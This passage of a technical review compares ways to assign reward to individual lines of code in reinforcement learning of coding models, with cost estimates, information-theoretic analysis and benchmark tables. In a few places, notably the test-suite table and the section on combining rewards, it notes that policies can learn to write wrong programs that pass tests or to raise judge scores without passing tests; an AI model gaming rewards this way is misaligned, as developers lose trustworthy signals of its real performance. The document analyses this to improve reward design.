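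The locations were also of limited use for repair. When Jha had the models rewrite only the most suspicious lines, 4.4% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 10.1% when they wrote a new program from scratch and about 1% when they rewrote a random passage of the same length. The gap between 4.4% and 1% suggests that the score picks out faulty lines better than chance, although the difference was not statistically significant for any single model. In nearly half the attempts at the suspicious lines, the model wrote the same code again. The study involved no training, so a location that didn't help a model fix one program might still help a policy learn from many.

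### Comparing variables with a reference solution

Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA), which Kumar and colleagues published in March 2026, is designed for programs like `max_run` that run to the end but give a wrong answer. It runs the faulty program alongside a reference solution and finds the first point where their variables differ.

In EGCA, a debugging model first reads the task and the reference solution and lists constraints on the program's structure, such as which data structures it may use. The policy gets these constraints in its prompt and writes 16 programs. Each program's reward is its pass rate, or 0 if it breaks a constraint. EGCA subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward to get the advantages, as GRPO does, and then sorts the programs into four classes.

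| Class | Programs in it | Share | Tokens that get the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Don't compile, or crash | 8% | Those at the location of the error |
| Constraint | Break a constraint or are built too differently from the reference | 12% | All |
| Logic | Run to the end but fail a test | 35% | Those in the block where the variables first differ |
| Correct | Pass every test | 45% | All |

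For a program in the logic class, EGCA runs the program and the reference on the first test that the program fails. It records the variables after each block of code, about 12 times per program on average. Suppose the reference is a copy of `max_run` that starts `best` at `nums[0]`. On the input [−2, −1], the variables in the two programs have the following values.

| Point in the program | `cur` in both | `best`, faulty program | `best`, reference |
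|---|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | – | 0 | −2 |
| After line 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| After the first number | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| After the second number | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The values differ from line 2 onward, so EGCA puts the whole advantage on line 2. The `def` line and the harmless 0 in line 3 get no penalty. If the advantage is −0.5 and line 2 has four tokens, each token gets −0.125. Spreading the same −0.5 over all 60 or so tokens would give each of them about −0.008, so the update against the faulty 0 is about 15 times as strong with EGCA.

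The method can also find faults inside a loop that works most of the time. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a function that should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence but compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. On [1, 3, 3, 5] it returns 4 instead of 3. The faulty comparison also runs on inputs that give the right answer, so a record of which lines ran wouldn't identify it as the fault. The faulty and correct programs first differ when the loop compares one 3 with the other, and EGCA blames the comparison.

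The blamed location depends on how the reference solves the task. If the reference kept `best = 0` and handled all-negative lists just before line 7, the variables would agree until the end of the loop, and the blame would fall there. A reference can also differ harmlessly, for example by starting `cur` at minus infinity. That works as well as 0, but it would appear as the first difference even if the program's real fault came later. Kumar and colleagues therefore have the debugging model choose the block, using both programs and their recorded variables, so the labels depend on the model's judgment of which difference matters as well as on execution.

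EGCA blames only the first difference, which is a drawback when a repair has several parts. In Wong and Tan's highest-common-factor function, it would blame line 3 and put no penalty on line 5, although the reference solution changes both.

Using the pass rate as the reward causes a more serious problem. The faulty `max_run` can then have a positive advantage, such as +0.56 when the other three programs in its group fail every test. EGCA's formula assigns all of that credit to `best = 0`, the one line that should become less likely. An all-or-nothing reward would prevent this, because a program that fails a test could never score above its group's average. Alternatively, a developer could apply the logic rule only when the advantage is negative.

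### What the comparison with a reference added

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on APPS+. The table shows pass@1 for EGCA, earlier methods, and versions of EGCA that put the blame in the wrong place.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| RLTF | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| StepCoder's masking | 78.7% | 67.0% |
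| EGCA | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| EGCA, blaming the last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| EGCA, blaming a random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Debugging model's critique as the reward | 76.3% | 66.1% |

EGCA took 18% longer than GRPO. Its lead of 3.1 points on HumanEval amounts to about five problems, and Kumar and colleagues give one score per method without error bars. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven because only EGCA used the constraints. The version that blames a random block is probably a fairer comparison, if it kept the constraints and changed only the location. EGCA leads that version by 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP, so concentrating the update on a few tokens seems to help only if those tokens are chosen correctly.

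In the last row, the debugging model's critiques replace execution and serve as a dense reward, which gives feedback at many points in the program. The policy trained this way did worse than with tests alone, and on HumanEval it did worse than the untrained model. Text2Grad improved a policy using a model's marks, but those marks came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that was given the test results.

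The debugging model has to be fairly capable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, EGCA scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, slightly below GRPO on both. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 83.7% and 67.8%, so the much stronger model helped on only one of the two benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues argue that the policy isn't simply learning to code from the debugger, since it scored 8.2 points higher on HumanEval than the small debugger did when it wrote programs itself. This is weak evidence because the policy was already 7.9 points ahead before training.

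EGCA also needs a reference solution for every task, and the policy's programs have to be structured like it. A correct `max_run` could keep a running total and subtract the smallest earlier total, without using `cur`. EGCA could put that program in the constraint class, and if it broke a listed constraint, its reward would be 0 even though it passes every test. Kumar and colleagues think such cases are rare in their data and suggest skipping the constraint checks for programs that pass. This seems wise even if such cases are rare, because the penalty discourages correct programs.

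EGCA suits a late stage of training, when many programs are nearly right. A weak policy mostly writes programs that crash or take the wrong approach, and EGCA treats those almost the same way GRPO does. Kumar and colleagues haven't tested it on larger policies or on programs that span several files. Such programs would also need a reference program whose variables can be matched with those in the policy's program, which is much harder to arrange than for a seven-line function.

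### Finding the code behind a web page's behaviour

Interactive web pages rarely have a reference solution to compare with, since two good versions of the same game may share almost no code. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric instead. Each item describes something a user could check, such as whether a panel opens after a click. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reports the items that a page fails and quotes the code it identifies as the cause. Software then searches for related code, such as the function containing the quoted passage and other functions that use the same variables.

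The judge reads the code and predicts what the page would do instead of running it, so this is execution only in a loose sense. The judge could therefore be too lenient, like some of the Qwen Team's graders.

The marks change how strongly GRPO updates each token, and the rule depends on whether the page did better or worse than its group.

| Code | Weight if the advantage is negative | Weight if it is zero or positive |
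|---|---|---|
| Quoted by the judge | 3 | 1 |
| Related to the quoted code | 1.5 | 1 |
| All other code | 1 | 1.2 |

If a page included `max_run` and had an advantage of −0.5, the tokens in line 2 would get −1.5. If the advantage were +0.56, they would get +0.56, while unmarked code would get +0.67. In that case the faulty line would still become more likely, but it would get less credit than the code around it, whereas EGCA would give it all the credit.

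Jin and colleagues trained a 124-billion-parameter model, Ling-3.0-Flash, on 3,626 requests. They measured the share of pages that passed on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small web applications.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.9% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 27.0% |
| Graded reward | 33.0% |
| Graded reward, always penalising marked code | 37.0% |
| Graded reward with the weights above | 41.3% |

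The all-or-nothing reward was almost useless here, although it did as well as the pass rate in Li and colleagues' experiments with unit tests. A page gets a reward only if it satisfies every item on its rubric, so many groups probably had no successful page.

Adding the weights raised the pass rate by 8.3 points, a much larger gain than EGCA's. Part of the gain may come from stronger updates rather than better-placed ones. The weights don't average 1, so a page with 10% of its tokens quoted and 20% related would get a total negative update 30% larger than usual. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the weights change the size of the update, but they didn't try the same weights on randomly chosen code, which would have shown how much the location matters.

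Penalising marked code even in above-average pages scored 4.3 points lower, although it would make line 2 less likely in every group. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower score to the rule overriding the comparison between pages, which GRPO learns from. Another possibility is that the judge sometimes quotes sound code, and penalising that code in the group's best pages does more damage than leaving a real fault unpenalised.

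Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and trace successful actions. Their system, WebCatalyst, trains a model mainly on small browser games. An agent plays each game for up to eight turns, and a judge scores every action and then the whole page. For each successful action, the system records the browser's call stack, which lists the running function and the chain of calls that led to it.

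They don't trace failed actions, because the cause may be missing code, which a call stack can't show. For example, a key press may do nothing because the game has no function for that key.

The weight of a token depends on d, the smallest number of calls between its function and the innermost function in any of the recorded stacks:

w = 1 + 0.5 · sign(A) · 0.9ᵈ

Code outside the recorded stacks has a weight of 1. In a page with a positive advantage, the innermost function gets 1.5 and its caller gets 1.45. In a page with a negative advantage, they get 0.5 and 0.55, which reduces the penalty on working code in a bad page. The system then rescales the weights to average 1, so the gains can't come from a larger total update, as they might with Jin and colleagues' weights.

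The smallest unit that WebCatalyst can trace is a function. Suppose a page has a button that calls `max_run`, and the agent tries it on [1, 2, 3]. The button works, so all seven lines count as successful code, although one success doesn't show that every line is right. If the page scores badly for some other reason, line 2 gets only half the usual penalty.

Adding the traces raised the model's score on a set of 156 games from 70.3 to 75.3 out of 100. On ordinary web pages, accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.9%. The games improved by about five points in both function and appearance. It is a little odd that appearance improved as much as function when the traces record behaviour, so some of the gain may be chance. The traces more clearly sped up training, which reached a comparable reward in a little over half as many steps. On ordinary web pages, the model reached the same accuracy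 after about 30 steps instead of 70. Fewer steps save a lot of computation when every rollout needs an agent to play a game and a model to judge it.

### When the output is a single line

There is no need to find the line to blame when a code editor's completion is a single line. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reward a completion for resembling the original line in its characters and in the names it uses, with a bonus for being exactly one line long. They don't run the code, because building and testing whole projects would take too long. Their 7-billion-parameter model exactly reproduced 35.9% of the Python lines and 42.5% of the Java lines in their test set, compared with 35.1% and 37.5% after ordinary GRPO.

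Checking how closely a line resembles the original is a risky substitute for running the code. If the original line is `best = nums[0]`, the faulty `best = 0` scores about 0.95 out of 2 for resemblance, while the correct `best = float("-inf")` scores only about 0.5.

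## What each kind of annotation costs and how much it teaches

A developer pays for some annotation once per task and for some every time the policy writes a program. If F is the fixed cost for a task, v is the cost of labelling one rollout and N is the number of rollouts that get labels, then

cost per labelled rollout = F / N + v

Almost all the cost of unit tests is in F, while the cost of human critiques is all in v. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer spends an hour writing and checking tests for `max_run`, and the tests then label 800 rollouts, which comes to 4.5 seconds of work per rollout. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes per critique, or about 667 times as long. Each test suite in Li and colleagues' runs labelled about 223 programs, so an hour spent writing each suite would come to about 16 seconds per program.

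### Times, wages and prices

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) timed 18 developers as they chose between two programs. Each choice took 7.8 minutes on average. Three developers judged each pair, so a pair took 23.4 minutes of work, which would cost $6.10 at California's minimum wage. Their majority choice was right 84.9% of the time when one program was correct and the other wrong. On security they scored only 59.7%, mostly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, yet none reported low confidence.

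Liu and colleagues also asked which program the developers would rather use. Only 145 of 309 pairs yielded a preference without conflict between the developers. If these pairs took as long as the others, each usable preference took about 50 minutes of work, as long as a critique.

In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how long it takes to label single steps. Three of them spent 12 hours each checking a model's reasoning about programming problems and produced 836 usable steps, or one per 2.6 minutes of work. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.44. They labeled lines of reasoning rather than lines of code, but at the same pace `max_run` would take 18 minutes.

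Experienced programmers cost more than minimum wage, so the table prices human work at about $50 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid ($23 for 27 minutes).

| Annotation | Fixed cost per task | Cost per rollout | Total per rollout if N = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, one hour | $50 | Computing only | $0.06 |
| Rubric like FrontierCode's, 40 hours | $2,000 | A model judge's fee | $2.50 plus the fee |
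| Choice by one developer, 7.8 minutes | – | $3.25 ($6.50 per pair) | $3.25 |
| Critique by a person, 50 minutes | – | $42 | $42 |
| Review by Claude Opus 5 | – | $3 | $3 |
| Passages quoted by GPT-4o | – | $0.0025 | $0.0025 |

At these prices, tests are cheaper than human critiques from the second rollout onward and cheaper than Claude Opus 5's reviews from the seventeenth. GPT-4o's quotations have the lowest price, but they relied on test results, so the developer also had to pay for tests. The programs also differ in size. Claude Opus 5 reviewed changes to real projects, and reviewing a seven-line program would cost much less.

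Running the tests also slows training. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on test results took about twice as long as training on rewards computed only from the program's text (2.06 times as long for one model and 1.93 times for another).

Professionally made training tasks cost more than an hour of labor. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, at AI labs and at companies that sell such tasks. Most prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a very complex task could cost $20,000. The usual range works out to $0.25 to $2.50 per rollout if each task is used for 800 rollouts.

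Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate that training spends about $2,400 of computing on each task. If a flawed test suite wastes all of that, an extra $500 of checking pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a flaw by 21 percentage points. The estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by Mechanize, which builds such tasks and so has an interest in the conclusion. It also seems to have been a forecast, since Mechanize started from rollouts of about 100,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $1.50 each, and expected the cost per task to grow fivefold within a year. A rough estimate on Redwood Research's blog puts a hard software task at 100 to 1,000 rollouts costing $0.10 to $1 each, though one reader objected that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100.

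The price of a rollout matters because more rollouts are the main alternative to better labels. At $15 per million tokens, the roughly 60 tokens of `max_run` cost less than a tenth of a cent. One human critique costs as much as about 46,000 such programs, but only as much as 28 rollouts of 100,000 tokens. Human line labels are therefore easiest to justify for long, expensive rollouts, although those also take the longest to read.

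### Labels that go out of date

A test suite can label programs that the policy hasn't written yet, whereas a mark on line 2 labels only one program, and the policy can learn little more from it once it stops starting `best` at 0. Training may also update the policy several times while an annotator writes a critique, and by the time the critique is done, the policy would no longer write quite the same program.

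A reward model trained on annotators' marks can score new programs, so the developer pays once for a set of marks instead of paying for each rollout. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 critiques for $42,000 and uses them to train a reward model that scores all 786,432 programs in one of Li and colleagues' runs. The critiques then cost 5 cents per program. Spending an hour writing tests for each of the 3,521 tasks in that run would cost $176,000, or 22 cents per program.

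Human line labels can cost less than tests if a reward model can learn from few enough of them, but 1,000 critiques may be far too few. PRM800K, the mathematics dataset, covers 75,000 solutions. Critiques of that many programs would cost about $3.1 million, or $4 per program when spread over all the programs in the same run. The reward model's scores would also be less reliable than the human labels it learned from. PRLCoder's first PRM, for instance, recognised only 65% of its negative examples. The reward model also needs new labels as the policy's mistakes change.

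### Falling model prices

Models are taking over more of this work as they get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price falls by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, and by 32% a quarter after two years.

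The five benchmarks behind this estimate cover mathematics, science and games but not programming (described in full in Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). *The Price of Progress* (2025), which includes software engineering, estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. A review that costs $3 today would cost 12 cents in two years at 5-fold and 2 cents at 13-fold. A human critique would presumably still cost about $42.

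The falling price of models is a strong reason to have them label lines instead of people, but a weaker reason to move from tests to line labels, because it also makes writing tests and sampling rollouts cheaper. If a model's line label and a rollout both fall to a tenth of their price, the price of one label still buys as many rollouts as before.

### How much information a label carries

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a label can teach. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a program passes with probability p, the result carries on average

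H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 50%. A choice between two programs also carries at most 1 bit. Finding the one faulty line among n equally suspicious lines gives log₂ n bits, which is 2.8 for the seven lines of `max_run` and 6.6 for a program of 100 lines.

Mistakes reduce these amounts sharply. A yes-or-no label that is right with probability a carries 1 − H(a) bits if both answers are equally likely and equally prone to error. If an annotator names the right line with probability a and otherwise picks one of the other lines at random, the mark carries

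log₂ n − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(n − 1)

bits.

| Label | Always right | Right 85% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict or choice | 1 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Faulty line among 7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Faulty line among 100 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

One verdict that is always right gives as much information as at least eight or nine verdicts that are right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent. The three developers who judged each of Liu and colleagues' pairs were right about 85% of the time on correctness, so they supplied about 0.39 bits in 23.4 minutes, or one bit per hour of work. The best model judge in that 2024 study was right 68.9% of the time and supplied 0.11 bits, but it cost about 6 cents and gave roughly 27 times as much information per dollar as the developers. Asking the same judge again wouldn't add much, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

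In a 100-line program, a line label that is wrong 30% of the time still carries nearly four times as much information as a perfect verdict. In `max_run`, it carries about as much as a perfect verdict.

A single test result carries less information than a critique, but tests make up for this by producing many results. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the policy solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. When the policy solves a task 2.5% of the time, one test result carries only 0.17 bits, but 800 results carry up to 135 bits and take an hour of the programmer's time. A critique that locates one fault among 100 lines carries 6.6 bits and takes 50 minutes.

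At a pass rate of 2.5%, all the rollouts fail in about two thirds of groups of 16. In those groups, line labels can still distinguish one part of a failed program from another.

A label with more information doesn't guarantee a better update. cRLHF, for instance, reduced its line marks to one number per program before updating the policy. A mark on an unusual mistake that the policy would never repeat also contains the full 6.6 bits, but the policy learns almost nothing from it.

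### When line credit reduces noise and when it misleads

*BoostAPR* gives a mathematical argument for line credit. The system trains a model to repair bugs in software projects. Its policy writes a patch, a list of lines to add and delete, and a reward model gives the patch a score. A second model scores each run of adjacent edited lines and divides the reward among them in proportion to

exp(score / 0.5)

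so the total stays the same. If a patch changed lines 2 and 6 of `max_run`, and the second model scored them 1 and 0, line 2 would get 88% of the reward.

The argument is that crediting fewer tokens makes the policy gradient less noisy. With a single reward R for the whole patch, one rollout gives the estimate R · Σₜ gₜ, where gₜ is ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). If the terms for different tokens are roughly independent, the variance of this sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens, T. If only k of the tokens get credit, it grows in proportion to k. For a patch of 100 tokens, crediting only the 20 that are edits would make the variance a fifth as large.

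But leaving a token out also removes its average contribution, E[R · gₜ], from the gradient. That contribution is zero only if the choice of token makes no difference to the expected reward. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and averaging more rollouts doesn't remove the bias.

Both effects appear in a simplified version of `max_run`. Suppose the policy gives `best` a correct starting value 40% of the time. Independently, 10% of the time it ends the function with a special case for all-negative lists, which makes the function pass even if the starting value is wrong. The pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%. The table gives the gradient with respect to the log-odds of each choice, and the variance when that gradient is estimated from one rollout with the expected reward subtracted from the reward.

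| Choice | True gradient | Variance from one rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct starting value or 0 | 0.216 | 0.016 |
| Special case or none | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| `x` or `n` as the loop variable, equally likely | 0 | 0.062 |

The name of the loop variable doesn't affect the result, so its term is only noise. Fifty such choices would add a variance of about 3.1, far more than the two choices that matter add. Putting all the credit on line 2 removes this noise, but it also removes the 0.054, so the policy never learns to add the special case.

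The biased estimate from line credit is closer to the true gradient than the unbiased one until the developer averages roughly 1,000 rollouts. Its squared bias is 0.054², or 0.0029, while the variance that line credit removes is about 3.1 divided by the number of rollouts. A single update rarely uses that many rollouts for one task, but bias, unlike noise, doesn't tend to cancel over successive updates.

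*BoostAPR* derives a fivefold reduction in gradient variance, which is too high for its own system. The proof starts from the raw reward, but PPO's value model already removes some of the noise. The proof also gives each token only its own share of the reward, whereas PPO passes later rewards back to earlier tokens. The gradient's measured signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.42 to 1.83. If the signal stayed the same and the ratio uses the standard deviation, the variance fell by a factor of about 1.7.

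### Program repair with and without line credit

*BoostAPR* also provides one of the better direct comparisons. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on bugs from Python projects, once with only the score for the whole patch and once with that score divided among the edited lines. The table shows pass@1.

| Benchmark | Bugs | Whole-patch reward | Reward divided among lines |
|---|---|---|---|
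| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Defects4J, Java projects | 835 | 19.2% | 24.8% |
| HumanEval-Java, short functions | 164 | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| QuixBugs, classic algorithms | 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Reinforcement learning with the whole-patch score had already added 14.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, and line credit added only 2.4 more. The gain from line credit was consistent, at 2.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter policy, 2.7 for a 16-billion-parameter policy, and 2.3 with GRPO instead of PPO.

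Line credit also saved rollouts, because the policy reached 38.3% after about 200 updates instead of 300. With 64 tasks per update and four rollouts per task, that is roughly 25,600 fewer rollouts. PPO took 30 GPU-hours in total, which puts the saving at about 10 GPU-hours. Training both reward models took 8 GPU-hours, so line credit may well have saved more computing time than it added.

The researchers labelled lines by running the patches. When a patch passed, they labelled every edited passage as good. When it failed, they blamed the passages in the error's stack trace where possible, and otherwise used a cruder rule based on whole functions. In a check of 50 labels of each kind, stack-trace labels matched human judgement 82% of the time and whole-function labels 64%. Line credit added 3.6 points on bugs resembling training examples with good stack traces, and 1.1 points on the rest.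 This supports the idea that accurate labels matter, although the researchers divided the bugs into these two groups after training.

In a small side experiment, the researchers gave 80 hand-checked line labels five times the usual weight, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.7% to 42.1%. Those labels would cost only about $1,800 even if each took 27 minutes, as it did for Chen and colleagues' annotators. But the 1.4-point gain amounts to seven more bugs fixed, and the paper doesn't report a repeat of the experiment.

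The main result is less certain than it looks. The researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points for the gain on SWE-bench Verified across three training runs. In one run, the policy trained with line credit fixed 30 bugs that the other policy missed, but missed 18 that the other fixed. The paper gives a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, but the usual two-sided McNemar test gives about 0.08, or 0.11 in its exact form. By that test, if the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in roughly one run in ten.

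There is also no version that divides the reward among random lines. Kumar and colleagues used a similar control for Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens gave 37.6%, and dividing it among statements gave 40.3%, almost the same as dividing it among lines.

### An older result in favour of outcomes

Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with models from 2024. Their method, ORPS, guides a search rather than training the policy. A model writes several programs, runs them and criticises the results, and the search continues from the highest-scoring attempts. On 162 difficult problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 59.9% when the search scored finished programs and 38.3% when it scored individual lines of reasoning. With separately trained scorers, the figures were 37.0% and 32.1%, respectively.

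Most of the larger gap probably comes from execution rather than from scoring by line. The scores for finished programs used the results of running them, while the line scores judged incomplete reasoning. When Yu and colleagues removed execution from ORPS, its result fell to 43.8%, which accounts for 16.1 of the 21.6 points.

They also compared methods that made the same number of model calls.

| Scoring method | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
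|---|---|---|---|
| ORPS, with execution | 48.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |
| Line scorer trained on 13,644 GPT-4o labels | 44.4% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| Line scorer trained on 836 human-checked labels | 40.7% | 38.3% | 42.0% |

More searching made the results worse with the GPT-4o labels. A longer search is more likely to find a bad program that the scorer overrates, and a policy in training could exploit the same weakness. The human-checked labels did about as well with a sixteenth as much data, though the scores are too noisy to rank the two sets.

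### Five cheap rewards compared

Ouyang and colleagues asked how much detail a reward needs when nobody labels individual lines. They used GRPO to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the hard problems from AceCoder's collection. Two were ordinary models that write from left to right, and two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, were diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points, over HumanEval, MBPP, harder versions of both, and LiveCodeBench.

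| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the expected format | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Valid syntax | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static check | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Test results | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checking as a reliable default because it is faster and did better than test results on three of the four models. The averages support this mainly for the diffusion models. On Seed-Coder the two rewards are nearly tied, and on Qwen2.5-Coder the static check made the model worse.

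Adding rewards together didn't reliably help. Summing the format and test rewards lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 47.6%, though neither reward alone lowered it nearly as much. Introducing four rewards one after another, from easy to hard, brought the score back to 64.6%, still slightly below the untrained model.

Every reward in the study was one number per program, so the results don't show whether line labels would have done better. But some of the changes that ordinary rewards produced were as large as the gains researchers report for line labels. A developer should therefore tune the outcome reward before comparing it with anything more expensive.

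### How strong the evidence is

Most of the reported gains are close to the limits of what the benchmarks can measure. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 3.1 points, which is as large as Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment's lead over GRPO. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, because most problems are either easy or hard for both. Even so, if two policies disagreed as often as the two in *BoostAPR*, a benchmark would need about 1,300 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.4 points. Sampling more programs per problem gives a better estimate of each policy's score on those problems, but it doesn't make up for having few problems.

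Training also adds randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce different results. *BoostAPR* used three runs for its main comparison, while many other studies report a single score per method.

Most of the policies had 15 billion parameters or fewer. Exceptions include *BoostAPR*'s largest policy and the 124-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues trained to write web pages. A stronger policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, which could make line labels more useful, but its remaining mistakes are harder to locate.

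The biggest gap is the lack of comparisons at equal total cost. Dai and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and *BoostAPR* all compared line-level training with some form of outcome reward. None of them gave the outcome reward the same total budget, for example by spending the cost of the line labels on better tests or more rollouts. Yu and colleagues equalised the number of model calls, but only for search. The published gains therefore show that line labels can help, but not that they are the best use of the money.

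The table compares the four units on typical figures from these studies. The reliability figures measure different things, so they are not a ranking.

| Unit | Cost | Reliability | Coverage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | An hour or more per task, then only computing | CodeContests-O passed 89% of correct programs and failed 91% of wrong ones | Every rollout for the task, but only behaviour that the tests check | Wrong programs that pass, which the policy can learn to write |
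| Whole program | A full reading of each rollout, or about $3 for a model's review of a project change | Maintainers accepted 68% of human changes that projects had already merged | Anything a reader can notice, including design and readability | Judges who are lenient, inconsistent or easy to impress |
| Pair | 7.8 minutes per developer | Three developers together were right 85% of the time on correctness | Differences between two programs for one task | Choices that depend on style, length or position |
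| Line | About 50 minutes for a human critique, or a fraction of a cent for a model's marks | Stack-trace labels matched human judgement 82% of the time | One program, unless a reward model extends the labels | Blame on the wrong line, and labels that go out of date |

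## Combining signals and testing whether line labels pay

Developers often have several annotations for the same program, such as test results, a rubric score and line labels, but training usually needs a single reward. They can combine the scores using a weighted sum, a gate or ordered stages.

### Sums, gates and stages

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A gate, like the blockers in FrontierCode, counts one score only if another is high enough. Ordered stages, like CodeRL's four reward levels, give a program a higher reward for each stage it passes.

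Suppose a policy writes the faulty `max_run` and a correct program full of repeated code and meaningless names. A judge gives the first a quality score of 0.9 and the second 0.3.

| Reward | Faulty `max_run` | Correct but untidy program |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.75 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sum of pass rate and quality, equal weights | 0.825 | 0.65 |
| Gate: 0 if any test fails, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × quality | 0 | 0.65 |

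The sum ranks the broken program higher whenever quality has more than about 29% of the weight. The gate can't rank it higher if at least one test exposes the fault.

Using an all-or-nothing test reward in the sum would fix this ranking. With equal weights, a failing program then gets at most 0.5 and a passing one at least 0.5. But when every program in a group fails, only the quality scores determine the advantages. Suppose four failing programs have quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the first three get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. Cutting the weight of quality to 1% would not change these advantages, because the division cancels the weight. On hard tasks, where many groups contain no correct program, the policy would learn to raise the quality score without passing the tests.

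Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found in *GDPO* that lowering a reward's weight is an unreliable way to set priorities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward by a quarter or a half hardly changed how many answers to competition problems were too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. Only the 57.7% result beat the model's score before training, which was 55.4%, when most of its answers were too long.

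Masud and colleagues recommend using execution as the main reward wherever a program can be run, and other signals only as supplements. They advise against sums in which a high score on another signal can make up for failed tests. Yet fixed weighted sums are common in the work they surveyed, and few papers explain how the scores were put on a common scale.

Rewarding ordered stages suits a policy whose programs often fail before they reach the tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) sorted a model's failures by type, then gave a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also ran without an error and 0.6 if it also printed any output. It added up to 0.4 more, depending on the share of tests passed. If `max_run` printed its result, it would get 0.9, and so would `return sum(nums)`. For a policy whose programs nearly always run, these stages amount to a pass-rate reward, which Li and colleagues found no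 reliable reason to prefer.

A reward for running without errors can also make errors rarer without producing more correct programs. When Liu and colleagues added one to their method, errors fell on all four sets of programming problems, but so did the share of tests passed, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. When the reward was added to ordinary GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four sets.

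Developers can also require an output to pass a check before it earns a sum of other signals. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which trains a model to write unit tests, gives 0 to a test suite that doesn't run. Any other suite scores 0.2 times the share of its tests that the reference solution passes, plus 0.8 times the share of planted faults that the suite catches.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the code works

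Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, compared a gate with a sum directly. Their policy writes out its reasoning before the program, and a reward model scores the reasoning. To train the reward model, they had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and spoiled versions of it. The spoiled versions contain factual errors, missing steps or irrelevant detours. The reward model learned to rank the improved version above the original and the original above the spoiled one. The policy's reward is

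R = F + T + T · Q

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and Q is the reasoning score, from 0 to 1. A response that explains how to handle an all-negative list gets no credit for the explanation if its program still starts `best` at 0 and fails. When every program in a group passes, the policy can still learn from differences in Q.

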